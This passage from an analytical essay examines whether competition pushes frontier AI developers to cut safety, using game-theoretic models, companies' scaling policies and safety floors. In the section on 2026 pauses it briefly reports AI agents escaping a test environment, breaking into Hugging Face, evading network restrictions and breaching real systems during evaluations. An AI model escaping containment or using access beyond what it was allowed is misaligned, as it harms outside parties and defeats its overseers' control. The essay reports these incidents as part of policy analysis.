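Volunteers may also behave differently from companies. The volunteers spent about 20 minutes on the task and had a few pounds at stake. Companies have boards and lawyers, expect to meet the same rivals for years, and can negotiate. They also see much less of each other's safety work than the volunteers did, which should make copying harder. A company with a valuable future might be more careful than a volunteer, or less careful if most of the harm would fall on outsiders, which could not happen in this game. The experiment is some evidence that people hurry when a rival does, but it is little evidence of how strongly a company would respond.

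### Policies that depend on what rivals do

The clearest evidence that companies respond to competition is what they have written about it. In 2023, Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic dropped that promise in version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026.

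In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic attributes the weakening of its promise to pause to a collective action problem. It argues that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong protections, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic adds that this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for. The company therefore acted in anticipation of pressure, before any pause had made it fall behind.

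The policy now separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The two differ most for AI that could automate the work of top research teams. Anthropic recommends that every developer of such a system make a strong argument that not even a powerful state could use or steal it to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic itself promises ambitious security research, detailed logs of its own AI development, and public reports with outside review. It says it cannot guarantee the safety of such advanced AI on its own.

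An appendix sets out when competitors' behaviour would bind Anthropic to do more:

- If Anthropic has a clear lead with a highly capable model, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- If every competitor with such a model can make that argument, Anthropic will match or exceed their overall level of protection, and delay until it can.
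- If one competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, still has an appendix on competitors. Its first two commitments fit the theory well. A company far ahead gains little from rushing, and a company in a stag hunt will be careful if it is confident the others will be too. The appendix contains no promise to delay when Anthropic is level with a careless rival, which is where Dafoe's curve is likely to be steepest.

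Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, gave Time magazine the same explanation. According to PC Gamer, he said that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Conduct may have changed less than the written policy, though. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, raised the possibility that Anthropic had already been making release decisions by judgment, in which case the new text only made that practice explicit.

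The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* contains a narrower exception. OpenAI may lower its required safeguards in an area if it can rigorously confirm that another developer has released a system with dangerous capabilities in that area and without comparable protection. The change must not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and OpenAI must acknowledge it publicly and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

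These conditions limit the damage, but they compare OpenAI with its least careful rival, and it is easy to be more protective than a rival with almost no safeguards. The condition on overall risk is stricter, though it also becomes easier to meet once a dangerous system is available elsewhere. OpenAI's safety advisers may also consider other companies' deployments when they judge ordinary releases. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the exception when it appeared. In August 2026, OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework.

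Neither policy proves that a company has cut back its testing, but press reports provide more direct evidence. According to The Decoder, reports published shortly before the 2025 framework said that OpenAI had significantly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. Competition is an obvious explanation, but automation is another. The framework relies on automated tests for every covered model and adds slower expert investigations where they seem necessary. OpenAI could therefore be learning as much from the shorter reviews as it did from the longer ones, or it could be learning less.

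### The pauses of 2026

Several decisions in 2026 suggest that competition leaves AI companies some room to slow down. In July, OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI had paused two weeks of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and was keeping its largest planned run on hold. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that the company had also moved resources to safety. Anthropic paused some training that summer too, after finding that its own models had breached real systems during evaluations.

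On 20 September, an OpenAI model in training got around network restrictions and gained limited internet access. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. It also held back the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, OpenAI accepted that its new safety procedures would slow its releases.

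Anthropic then announced on 30 November that it would postpone the initial training of its next top model from that month to January, a delay of six weeks or more. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), the company had moved dozens of engineers from capability work to areas such as safety and security, and was moving more than 100 other employees.

No rule required OpenAI's rivals to pause when it did. The Next Web reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI's new monitoring required roughly 20 percent more computing power, a rare public figure for part of the safety tax. OpenAI said in *People must remain in control of the future* that its September pause had come "at a real competitive cost" and that it did not know whether other laboratories applied comparable standards. Companies have reasons to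 exaggerate their sacrifices, but if the statement is true, OpenAI paused despite feeling competitive pressure.

Incidents are the most convincing explanation for OpenAI's pauses. The pauses followed specific failures, and the company used the time to work on the safeguards that had failed. An incident can change a developer's choice by changing its beliefs about the danger, even if the race stays just as competitive. In the two-developer example, a developer no longer gains by being Fast once each Fast developer adds more than 37.5 percentage points of accident risk. A company wouldn't have to become that pessimistic to pause for two weeks, because a short delay would set it back much less than giving up the contest.

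OpenAI's framework, which allows the company to relax its safeguards because of a rival, also gave it a reason to add some. The framework requires extra safeguards during development, as well as before release, for any model that reaches the highest level of dangerous capability. OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model at that level, in cybersecurity.

Safety incidents are a weaker explanation for Anthropic's winter delay. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that no safety incident had caused the delay and that the company wanted stronger safeguards before training its next generation of models. The summer's events may still have influenced that judgment.

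It is harder to tell how much liability and reputation contributed. The July break-in affected an identifiable company, which makes legal responsibility easier to establish than for harm spread across the public. But OpenAI attributed its pauses to safety and security, though companies seldom advertise their legal exposure. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that former researchers issued public warnings and employees resigned before OpenAI discussed a wider slowdown. Laboratories compete for researchers, so losing their trust could itself be a competitive disadvantage.

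Investors could push a company to speed up because they want growth, or to slow down because a serious accident could destroy much of its value. According to the Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, OpenAI said it would not go public in 2026 while it continued its safety work. Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November and announced its delay 11 days later, so preparing for a share sale did not prevent it from planning a delay.

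Expected regulation probably played some part. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a document on how its practices align with legal requirements in California and the European Union. A company that expects every developer to face similar rules soon has less to lose by adopting them early. But a binding federal rule in the United States was uncertain, and President Donald Trump was resisting calls for a slowdown. The companies may also have hoped to influence future legislation, since a costly pause makes a request for common rules more believable.

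Siddiqui also notes that heavy use of Astra had left OpenAI so short of computing power that it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. Pausing training is less of a sacrifice when existing customers need the machines, but the shortage does not explain why OpenAI paused immediately after the September incident.

OpenAI may also have expected its rivals to reciprocate. Sam Altman, its chief executive, discussed a coordinated voluntary pause at a staff meeting in September. After Amodei published an essay calling for slower development, Altman said OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment to give outside evaluators regular access. In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, believable restraint by one firm can lead others to slow down. The model cannot explain OpenAI's first pause, which came before these exchanges.

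The pauses were also partial and mostly short. OpenAI's summer pause stopped one kind of training for two weeks, though its largest planned run and some research on Astra were still on hold when Axios reported the pause. The September halt lasted 11 days. During its longer delay, Anthropic continued smaller-scale research, which Amodei said would make up some of the lost time. A company can accept such delays without falling behind if it is more than a few weeks ahead or if its rivals are slowing down too. The pauses show that companies can hold back despite competition, at least after a scare, but not that one would stop for a year while a close rival caught up.

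### Telling competition from other causes

Companies may reduce testing for reasons other than competition. When OpenAI revised its framework in 2025, it removed persuasion from the risks covered, saying that persuasion risks did not meet its definition of severe harm and needed solutions across society. In 2024, Anthropic lengthened one interval between evaluations from three months to six, saying that the shorter interval had led its teams to put frequent testing ahead of other evaluation work. Both companies gave reasons unrelated to rivals, although a company in a hurry could give the same ones.

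Better data could help to separate the two.

| Data | Pattern that would suggest competition | What is public |
|---|---|---|
| Days and staff hours spent testing each model | Testing shrinks around rivals' launches and recovers in quieter periods | Release dates and descriptions of tests, but durations mostly through press reports |
| Safety spending, staff and computing power each month | Resources move to product work after a rival's launch | Occasional figures, such as OpenAI's 20 percent monitoring cost |
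| Flaws discovered after release | More flaws in models released close to a rival's launch than in similar models released at other times | Some incidents and outside test results |
| Records of release decisions | Managers cite a rival's schedule when they shorten or skip tests | Very little |

If automation were the main cause, testing time would fall steadily and the number of missed flaws would not rise. If developers simply lacked good tests, their testing would be weak even when no rival was close.

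The comparison would still be difficult. Companies often anticipate a rival's launch, so they may rush before it happens. A new technique or a fresh supply of chips can also lead several companies to release models at once, even if none is reacting to the others. There are only a few frontier developers, each with a handful of major releases a year, so one unusual model could change the result. Monthly figures from several companies over several years would be far more informative than a single before-and-after comparison.

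Outsiders would also need a way to check the figures. OpenAI has published a measure of how well its successive models predict text, to help establish a common way to track progress. But InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reported that the values come from internal code and that third parties cannot verify them. Safety spending would be even harder to compare, because companies could disagree about which work counts as safety. Monitoring a model, for example, can make it both safer and more useful.

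Anthropic's policy does provide one direct source of evidence. The company must publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months. If it considers industry-wide risk high and justifies going ahead partly because rivals pose the same risk, it must explain how its models and safeguards compare with theirs and how the comparison affected its decision. If that argument plays a major role, Anthropic's board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which also oversees the company, must approve the report. OpenAI's promise to acknowledge any relaxation of its safeguards would also leave a public record. But both provisions apply only when a company openly relies on a rival's conduct, so they would not cover a manager who quietly cuts a week of testing to meet a launch date.

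## The case for a safety floor that binds every developer

Several companies have said, in policies or in public, that they would be more careful if their rivals were. A safety floor would turn that wish into law, and its supporters expect it to ease the race as well. Their argument has five steps:

1. Developers would choose more safety if their rivals did the same.
2. At present, none of them can be sure that its rivals will.
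3. A floor that binds every developer supplies that assurance.
4. The floor covers the corners that developers would otherwise cut.
5. Competitive pressure therefore falls.

### Compulsion and reassurance

The two-developer example contradicts the first step. Developer A gains 22 by choosing Fast even when B is Careful, so B's care gives A no reason to be careful too. A ban on Fast would still help because it would require both developers to be Careful. Each would then expect 50 instead of 40, and the accident risk would fall from 20 percent to zero. Each developer would vote for a ban that bound them both, but would break it if it could do so unnoticed.

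So a floor can work even if no developer would copy a careful rival, as long as they all prefer a contest in which everyone is careful to one in which everyone is fast. To deter Fast in this example, the expected fine must exceed 22. If the regulator catches one offender in four, the fine itself must exceed 88, most of the value of the prize. In the stag hunt version, where going Fast alone has a lower payoff, a developer prefers Careful if it is confident enough that its rival will be Careful. A regulator could then miss some violations and still keep both developers careful, because the rule mainly has to reassure each developer that the other will be careful.

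Volunteers in Fernández Domingos and Han's study seemed to copy a rival's Unsafe choices, which gives the stag hunt view some support. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, both mutual restraint and endless racing are equilibria when the danger is moderate, so each firm would hold back if it trusted the other to do the same. Greater danger, faster safety research and more patient firms all favour restraint.

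Firms in that model can provide some of the assurance themselves, because each knows that rushing ahead now could start a race later. Gan notes, in a summary of Fudenberg and Koh's work, that hidden capabilities make this restraint harder to sustain, so a floor that required disclosure might help even if it forbade nothing. But the firms in these models choose how fast to move, so the results support a rule on pace more directly than a safety floor.

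The floor also has to bind every serious competitor. If it applied only to A, A would be as badly off as if it had restrained itself voluntarily. B would have as much reason to hurry as before, and A would have a strong reason to move abroad or campaign against the rule.

### A lawful way to race

Suppose the ban on Fast binds both developers and works perfectly, but the safety floor still allows another way to get ahead, called Scale. It might mean buying far more computing power than the rival. Scale costs 15, beats Careful 80 percent of the time and adds 5 percentage points of accident risk for each developer that uses it.

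If only A chooses Scale, A expects 0.95 × 0.8 × 100 − 15 = 61 and B expects 0.95 × 0.2 × 100 = 19. If both choose Scale, each expects 0.9 × 0.5 × 100 − 15 = 30. A gains 11 by choosing Scale whether B chooses Careful (61 instead of 50) or Scale (30 instead of 19). B faces the same payoffs, so both choose Scale.

| Rule and result | Each developer expects | Probability of an accident | Gain from racing, whatever the rival does |
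|---|---|---|---|
| No floor, both Fast | 40 | 20% | 22 |
| Floor, with no other way to race | 50 | 0% | None |
| Floor, both choose Scale | 30 | 10% | 11 |

The floor has halved the accident risk, but the developers are still racing. The gain from racing has fallen only because Scale is expensive. Scale's lower accident risk adds 4 to the gain, as halving the risk of Fast did, but its cost subtracts 15. If Scale cost 3, the gain would be 23, slightly more than before the floor. If it cost more than 26, neither developer would use it. Whether a floor reduces pressure therefore depends on the cost of the best remaining way to get ahead.

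This could also change who supports the floor. Developers should welcome it if they expect the ban to end the race, which would raise their payoff from 40 to 50, and oppose it if they expect Scale to follow, which would lower their payoff to 30. The public might want the floor even then. It lowers the two developers' combined payoff by 20 and the chance of an accident by 10 percentage points, which is worthwhile overall if an accident does more than 200 points of damage to the public.

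A regulator might not anticipate Scale. If Fast and Scale are evenly matched, no developer uses Scale while Fast is lawful, because Fast is free and wins just as often. A regulator who studied only the corners that developers cut today would therefore miss it. Extending the floor to cover Scale later may also be difficult, because buying more computers isn't obviously a lapse in safety, and a limit on it would be closer to a rule on the pace of development.

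### Standards and delays before release

A floor can also apply to release decisions. *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* (Qi, 2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, models two firms whose products improve with development time. Better products earn more and do less harm, but waiting delays income, and the first firm to release takes more than half the market.

In the main numerical example, the first firm takes 70 percent. A firm with no rival would release at time 2.40 (in arbitrary units), when its product reaches 91 percent of its potential quality. With competition, firms release at 0.38, when quality is only 32 percent of its potential. The best release time for society is 2.64, a little later than a lone firm would choose, because firms ignore the harm they do to others.

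A minimum quality standard of 93 percent makes both firms wait until time 2.64 to release their products. A tax equal to the harm a product does delays release only until 0.78 and closes only 54 percent of the gap in social welfare, because a firm can pay the tax and still go first. A standard also helps if product development is unpredictable, because a firm can keep working until its product is good enough, however long that takes.

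However, the standard does not remove the reward for being first. Both firms release on the first permitted day. A firm that could release slightly earlier would take 70 percent of the market instead of half, raising its profit by about 40 percent. Qi's model therefore supports the claim that a floor makes products safer, but gives little support to the claim that it reduces competitive pressure.

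Two of the model's assumptions make the standard look better than it should. First, quality depends only on time, so a firm cannot develop faster by spending more, which rules out anything like Scale. Real companies could race to be the first to pass. Second, the model treats a more developed product as safer. That fits errors and unreliable answers better than dangerous capabilities, which may grow as an AI system improves.

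Qi claims that a mandatory delay would make products worse. Under such a rule, a firm announces that its product is finished, stops improving it and waits for a fixed period before release. Qi argues that firms would compete to announce first, so they would stop work earlier and release less developed products at the same time as before.

The preprint's own equations don't support this. The waiting period reduces the value of going first and of going second by the same proportion, so it cancels out when a firm compares them. Firms would announce at 0.38, when they would otherwise have released, and the same products would reach the public later. A delay could still lower quality if a firm had a fixed date to beat, such as the launch of a rival not bound by the rule. With a 90-day freeze, the firm would have to stop improving its model 90 days before that date. Qi accepts that delays may help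 if firms can keep improving their products while they wait, or if the review screens out bad ones.

The unregulated case also has a problem. Qi has both firms releasing at time 0.38, where each would earn about 0.15. By the same formulas, a firm that let its rival release first and waited until 2.40 would earn about 0.21, so the two firms would not both release early. The result for the standard still holds, because with the standard in force each firm earns about 0.36 and would earn less by waiting longer.

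Regulators would also have to write a standard that companies can apply. Qi points out that work on technical standards for the European Union's AI Act has run late, and that a standard nobody can define precisely may have the same effect as a delay. The Act also leaves companies free to release products earlier outside the European Union.

### A floor on the wrong company

Frontier developers often sell general-purpose models to other companies, which adapt them for uses such as medical screening. A legislature could set a safety floor for the company that builds the model, the company that adapts it, or both. In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) show that a floor can raise or lower safety depending on which of these companies it binds.

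In the game, the regulator first announces the safety floors, and the two companies then agree how to divide the revenue. Next, the general-purpose developer builds the technology to some level of safety, which the specialist can then raise but not lower. Revenue rises with the final level because customers pay for safety. In the simplest version, revenue equals the final safety level, and each company's cost is the square of the safety it adds.

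Suppose the companies divide revenue equally. Without a rule, each adds 0.25 of safety, so the product's safety reaches 0.50. Each earns half of 0.50 and pays 0.25², which leaves a profit of about 0.19.

Now the regulator requires the specialist, and nobody else, to deliver a product with a safety level of at least 0.49. The product already exceeds that level, but the rule lets the general-purpose developer do no safety work, because the specialist must make up the difference or abandon the product. The specialist still makes a tiny profit by complying, so it complies. Safety falls to 0.49, and the general-purpose developer's profit rises.

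| Floor | Safety added by the general-purpose developer | Final safety | General-purpose developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| 0.38 on the specialist alone | 0 | 0.38 | 0.190 | 0.046 |
| 0.49 on the specialist alone | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| 0.50 on the general-purpose developer and 1.00 on the specialist | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

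A floor of 0.38 cuts safety by almost a quarter, more than a floor of 0.49 does. If the floor is below 0.375, the general-purpose developer does better to ignore it and carry on as before. With a floor of 0.50 or above, the final safety level can't fall below its unregulated value. The danger therefore comes from floors slightly below what the industry already achieves, which are also likely to be the easiest to pass.

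Laufer and colleagues prove that some weak floor on the specialist backfires for every division of revenue in which both companies get a share. In their own example, the companies renegotiate after hearing the rule and choose the division that maximises their combined profit. Safety again falls from 0.50 to 0.49, but the general-purpose developer now takes about 88 percent of the revenue and the specialist makes no profit. In simulations where companies choose both performance and safety, a floor on the specialist alone leads the general-purpose developer to invest only in performance.

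Adequate floors on both companies have the opposite effect. In the last row of the table, safety doubles and both companies earn more. They couldn't achieve this with a promise alone. If the general-purpose developer added 0.50 first, the specialist would do best to add another 0.25 and stop. The specialist would earn about 0.31, more than the 0.25 it would get by keeping its promise, and the general-purpose developer would earn only 0.125, less than with no agreement. The floor makes the promise believable. The authors suggest this may explain why some companies ask for regulation.

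This strongly supports the idea that a common floor can provide assurance, but it also suggests that it matters which companies the floor covers. It is weaker evidence about a race between frontier developers, because the two companies are partners who share revenue from one product rather than rivals for a prize, and their customers pay for every improvement in safety. If customers couldn't recognise a safer product, both companies would lose that reason to invest, and safety would depend more on the floor.

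### When a rule suppresses useful risks

All this assumes that more caution would be an improvement. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, ask when it would benefit the developers themselves. Their model is a race over many rounds. In each round, a SAFE developer pays a safety cost *c* and advances one step. An UNSAFE developer pays nothing and advances *s* steps (*s* > 1), but risks a setback that destroys everything it has earned. Developers also split some income in each round according to their speed, and the winner of the race gets a large prize. Over time, developers tend to copy whichever strategies earn more.

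When the prize is close and much larger than the income along the way, the safety cost hardly matters. Two UNSAFE developers reach the prize *s* times as fast as two SAFE ones, but each keeps its half only if it avoids a setback, which happens with probability 1 − *p*. They do better than two SAFE developers if *s* × (1 − *p*) is greater than 1. Safety is therefore better for the developers as a group when

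*p* > 1 − 1/*s*.

Each developer's own incentive is different. An UNSAFE developer wins the whole prize against a SAFE rival and half of it against an UNSAFE one. A SAFE developer gets half against a SAFE rival and almost nothing against an UNSAFE one. If both kinds of rival are equally likely, SAFE earns more only when ½ is greater than 1½ × *s* × (1 − *p*), which means

*p* > 1 − 1/(3*s*).

If cutting corners makes a developer 50 percent faster (*s* = 1.5), the two thresholds are about 33 and 78 percent.

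| Risk of a setback | Better for the developers as a group | What they tend to choose | Effect of requiring SAFE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 33% | UNSAFE | UNSAFE | Suppresses useful risk-taking |
| 33% to 78% | SAFE | UNSAFE | Corrects a harmful race |
| Above 78% | SAFE | SAFE | Changes little |

A floor is thus useful only in the middle range of risk. At a risk of 20 percent, two UNSAFE developers earn 1.2 times as much as two SAFE ones, and a ban would take that gain away. At 60 percent they earn 0.6 times as much, but each would still rather be UNSAFE than risk losing to a faster rival. With more than two developers, the range in which they need a rule extends upwards until no safe range is left above it, because a larger group is more likely to include a developer willing to be UNSAFE.

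The lower threshold depends on whose welfare counts. Han and colleagues measure welfare by the average payoff of the developers in the race. In their model, the thresholds for a close prize stay the same when setbacks hurt the other developers, but harm to the public could change them a great deal. If each setback did as much harm to outsiders as to the developer, the threshold of 33 percent would fall to about 17 percent. If it did nine times as much harm to outsiders, the threshold would fall to about 3 percent. Much of the supposedly useful risk-taking would then need regulation.

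The upper threshold looks doubtful for another reason. Fernández Domingos and Han gave their volunteers the same relative speed and payoffs per round as this model's main examples, and tested one level of maximum risk in each of the model's three ranges. Volunteers at the highest level should have needed no rule, yet they chose Unsafe as often as those at the middle level. The thresholds compare developers that always cut corners with developers that never do, but the volunteers could cut corners in some rounds and not others.

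If the prize is far away, income from each round matters more, and careful strategies tend to win even without a rule. If the risk of a setback is also low, developers in the model can be too careful, and less monitoring makes them better off. Which case fits frontier AI depends partly on how the eventual prize compares with what companies already earn from AI.

The need for regulation also depends on who competes with whom. Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020) simulated the same race on networks of at least 100 developers in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*. When a few developers have many connections and most have few, unsafe behaviour becomes much less common, and regulators may be able to influence the whole network through a small minority. When every developer competes with all the others, or with the same number of neighbours, the need for rules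 hardly changes. The handful of frontier developers look more like a group where everyone competes with everyone, so the encouraging result for uneven networks probably applies better to the wider AI industry.

### Voluntary pledges with penalties

A regulator intervening only in the middle range would have to know the risk and the speed advantage in advance. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) considers this unrealistic for a new technology, whose dangers often become measurable only once people use it widely. In its model, cheap and effective penalties for all unsafe conduct also suppress risk-taking that would have benefited the developers. Public rewards for safe conduct are another possibility, but the paper proposes letting developers choose whether to be bound by safety commitments.

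Before each race, two developers can agree to be SAFE, but the agreement takes effect only if both accept it. If a developer accepts and then cuts corners, its partner or an outside institution imposes a penalty that slows it down. A developer that refuses can be UNSAFE without punishment, but developers that wanted an agreement then race against the refuser instead of staying careful.

That last condition is much of the reason such a pledge can work. Suppose both developers in the original two-developer example can sign one, and breaking it lowers a developer's payoff by more than 22. If both sign, each has an expected payoff of 50. If either refuses, both go Fast and each has an expected payoff of 40. Refusing no longer lets a developer exploit a careful rival, so both have a reason to sign. The pledge provides the same assurance as a compulsory floor would, but binds only the developers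 that want it.

In the simulations, developers that openly refuse to sign become the most common type when the risk is low. When the risk is at the lower end of the middle range, developers that sign, keep their word and punish cheats do best. At higher risks, most developers are SAFE without any agreement. The results are worse when punishment reduces the punisher's payoff as much as the offender's, because some developers then sign and cheat. Qi reaches a similar conclusion about release dates, finding that promises have no effect unless they are enforced. Credible promises move release to 2.40 and achieve almost the same social welfare as the ideal standard.

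Pledges are harder to arrange among several developers than between two. If three sign and a fourth refuses, the three must either let it pull ahead or abandon the caution they promised one another to race it. The 2021 model avoids this problem by limiting every agreement to two parties, and the paper leaves larger agreements to future research.

Pledges also don't protect outsiders when all the developers would rather take the risk. Two companies might refuse to sign because they expect to gain from moving faster, even though an accident would mainly hurt people who never agreed to the risk. A compulsory floor would bind both companies even if they refused to sign a pledge.

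## Why safety rules may leave the speed of the race unchanged

A safety floor can forbid the most careless choices and still let developers race by lawful means, as Scale did in the two-developer example. Gan's model of three competing laboratories helps explain this by showing what a developer weighs when deciding whether to slow down.

### The price of a month

Each laboratory divides its computing power among customers, safety research and capability research, and keeps the same split throughout the race. The race starts with AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A laboratory that puts 50 percent of its computing power into capability research and 5 percent into safety research finishes the race in 18 months. Cutting the capability share to 25 percent delays it by only about four months, because its stock of computers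 doubles every six months either way.

Danger comes from using a powerful system and from training a stronger one whose properties nobody yet knows. Safety knowledge builds up over time and reduces both dangers. Slower development gives safety researchers longer to prepare for each level of capability, but also prolongs the time spent at each level. In Gan's main case, the benefit of extra preparation outweighs the danger of longer exposure. If safety researchers learned nothing in the extra time, delay would only prolong the danger, and no laboratory would have a reason to slow down.

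The model adds up the danger over the whole period as cumulative hazard, *H*. The probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−*H*), so a probability of 75 percent corresponds to a hazard of about 1.39. A racing laboratory accepts one more month of delay only if the same delay, taken by every laboratory, would cut cumulative hazard by at least

*Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*.

Here *N* is the number of laboratories and *r* is the monthly discount rate, which measures how much less a payoff is worth if it comes a month later. Decisiveness is *κ*, and each month of head start multiplies a laboratory's odds against a rival by e^*κ*. The stakes enter through *π*, the share of the industry's final value that goes to the winner as a prize. With *N* = 3, *r* = 0.25 percent, *κ* = 0.075 and *π* = 0.5, the threshold is

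3 × 0.25% + 7.5% × 2 × 0.5 = 0.75% + 7.5% = 8.25%,

or about 8.3 percent a month. Laboratories choosing one pace together would require only *r*, or 0.25 percent.

Delaying by a month reduces a laboratory's expected payoff by 0.25 percent through discounting. It also lowers the laboratory's chance of winning from 33.3 to about 31.7 percent, a relative drop of 5 percent. Only half of the expected payoff depends on winning, so this drop reduces the payoff by another 2.5 percent, for a total loss of 2.75 percent. But the laboratory produces only a third of the industry's danger, so delaying alone removes only a third of the danger that a joint delay would. The laboratory will therefore wait only if the reduction in danger from a joint delay is worth at least 8.25 percent of its expected payoff, three times what it loses by waiting.

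When all three laboratories delay together, each one's chance of winning stays the same and the whole reduction in risk counts, so the only remaining reason not to delay is that later benefits are discounted. If the risk starts at 75 percent, a month's joint delay that lowered it to 73 percent would be barely enough to persuade a racing laboratory. Laboratories acting together would accept the same delay for a reduction of less than a tenth of a percentage point.

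### Safer and faster

The formula for the threshold does not include safety effort. Gan tests the implication by requiring every laboratory to put more of its computing power into safety, then letting each choose how much to use for capability research.

| Computing power required for safety | Capability research when racing | Probability of catastrophe when racing | Probability at a coordinated pace |
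|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | 75% | 5.8% |
| 10% | 58.9% | 67.5% | 5.0% |
| 25% | 75% | 53.6% | 4.1% |

Laboratories speed up because, with more safety knowledge, a delay removes less danger. An extra month's wait that was barely worthwhile under the old rule no longer is, so they put more computing power into research. Under Gan's equations, the 25 percent requirement would have lowered the risk to about 46 percent if research had stayed at half of computing power. The faster research cancels about a quarter of the improvement. The requirement still makes everyone a good deal safer, but it does not reduce what a laboratory gains by getting ahead.

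A government is unlikely to impose a policy as drastic as the one in the last column of the table. At 5 percent safety, the coordinated pace puts just 0.06 percent of computing power into capability research and stretches the 18 months to 69. If the coordinated pace could delay arrival by no more than 12 months, research would fall to 7.7 percent and the risk to 47 percent, with safety still at 5 percent. That risk is only somewhat lower than the 53.6 percent achieved by a fivefold increase in safety work during a race. A modest rule on pace and a very demanding safety floor are therefore closer in effect than the comparison between 53.6 and 4.1 percent suggests.

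Making the race less decisive would help about as much. If *κ* is halved, racing laboratories put 8 percent of their computing power into research and the risk is 49 percent. If it is doubled, they put in 95 percent, the model's maximum, and the risk is 81 percent.

Gan applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on safety controls and audits that six companies signed in September 2026. The accord sets no limit on speed, so each laboratory faces the same threshold as before and the race doesn't slow down. If the accord became law, the audits would be compulsory, but each laboratory would still choose its own speed. The audits could reduce risk by raising safety effort, within the limits in the table. The model doesn't include audits that find a dangerous system and hold it back for months, which would slow development directly. The result therefore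 applies best to audits that check procedures and rarely hold a system back.

### When one laboratory slows down

A rule limiting pace can have very different results from a single company's pledge to keep to the same limit. Gan holds one laboratory to a lower research share and lets its two rivals respond.

| Limit on research | Rivals' research if the limit binds one laboratory | Risk if it binds one | Risk if it binds all three | Share of the full reduction that one achieves |
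|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% | 27% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% | 28% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% | 30% |

Restraining one laboratory out of three achieves a little under a third of the reduction. Its rivals slow down here, although people often argue that rivals would fill the gap left by a company that paused. Even if the rivals had stayed at 50 percent, one laboratory's restraint at the strictest limit would have lowered the risk to about 61 percent, so most of the benefit comes from the restrained laboratory itself.

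By Gan's payoff formula, if one of the three laboratories adopts the strictest limit, its chance of winning falls from 33 percent to about 1 percent. Its expected payoff drops by about a fifth, even though everyone is more likely to survive, while each rival's payoff roughly doubles. If the limit bound all three, every laboratory's payoff would more than triple. A voluntary agreement to keep to the coordinated pace wouldn't last, because each laboratory would gain by speeding up.

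Rivals' willingness to slow down also depends on the size of the prize. With three laboratories, a small act of restraint makes rivals slow down if the prize is worth more than three times what each laboratory keeps regardless of who wins, and speed up if it is worth less. Gan's main case is exactly at this threshold, so rivals ignore a very small pledge and respond only to a larger one.

### How much weight the numbers can bear

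The 18 months and the 75 percent risk come from an illustrative scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Nobody has measured how decisive the race is either. Gan assumes that racing laboratories put half their computing power into research, then sets *κ* to the value that makes this their best choice. The threshold of 8.3 percent is therefore what it would take to explain such a fast race, given the other assumptions, and isn't evidence that laboratories race that hard.

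Two omissions matter more for the argument about safety floors: laboratories in the model don't choose their level of safety effort, and their payoffs exclude customer revenue. If they could choose, they would move all the computing power that serves customers into safety, because serving customers earns them nothing. The model therefore cannot show that competition drives down safety effort, or how much a floor would raise it. It also probably exaggerates how far laboratories would speed up. When they put 25 percent of their computing power into safety and 75 percent into research, they have none left for customers, and a company that needs income to pay for its next AI model couldn't do that for long.

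How much the prize contributes to the risk is also uncertain, because its effect depends on the safety externality. If the winner is chosen by lottery, so that speed no longer helps, the risk falls from 75 to 12 percent, which closes 91 percent of the gap between racing and the coordinated pace. If the prize still rewards speed but each laboratory has to count all the danger its research creates for the others, the risk falls to 33 percent. Removing the contest after that closes only 39 percent of the original gap. The average effect of removing the contest over the two orders is 65 percent. The order matters because a laboratory that counts only a third of the danger gives the benefits of speed three times as much weight relative to the danger as one that counts all of it.

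This second calculation supports policies that make developers pay for the harm they cause. In the two-developer example, making A compensate B for the added accident risk left most of the temptation in place. But in Gan's model, making each laboratory take into account the full danger to the industry more than halves the risk, even though the race for the prize continues.

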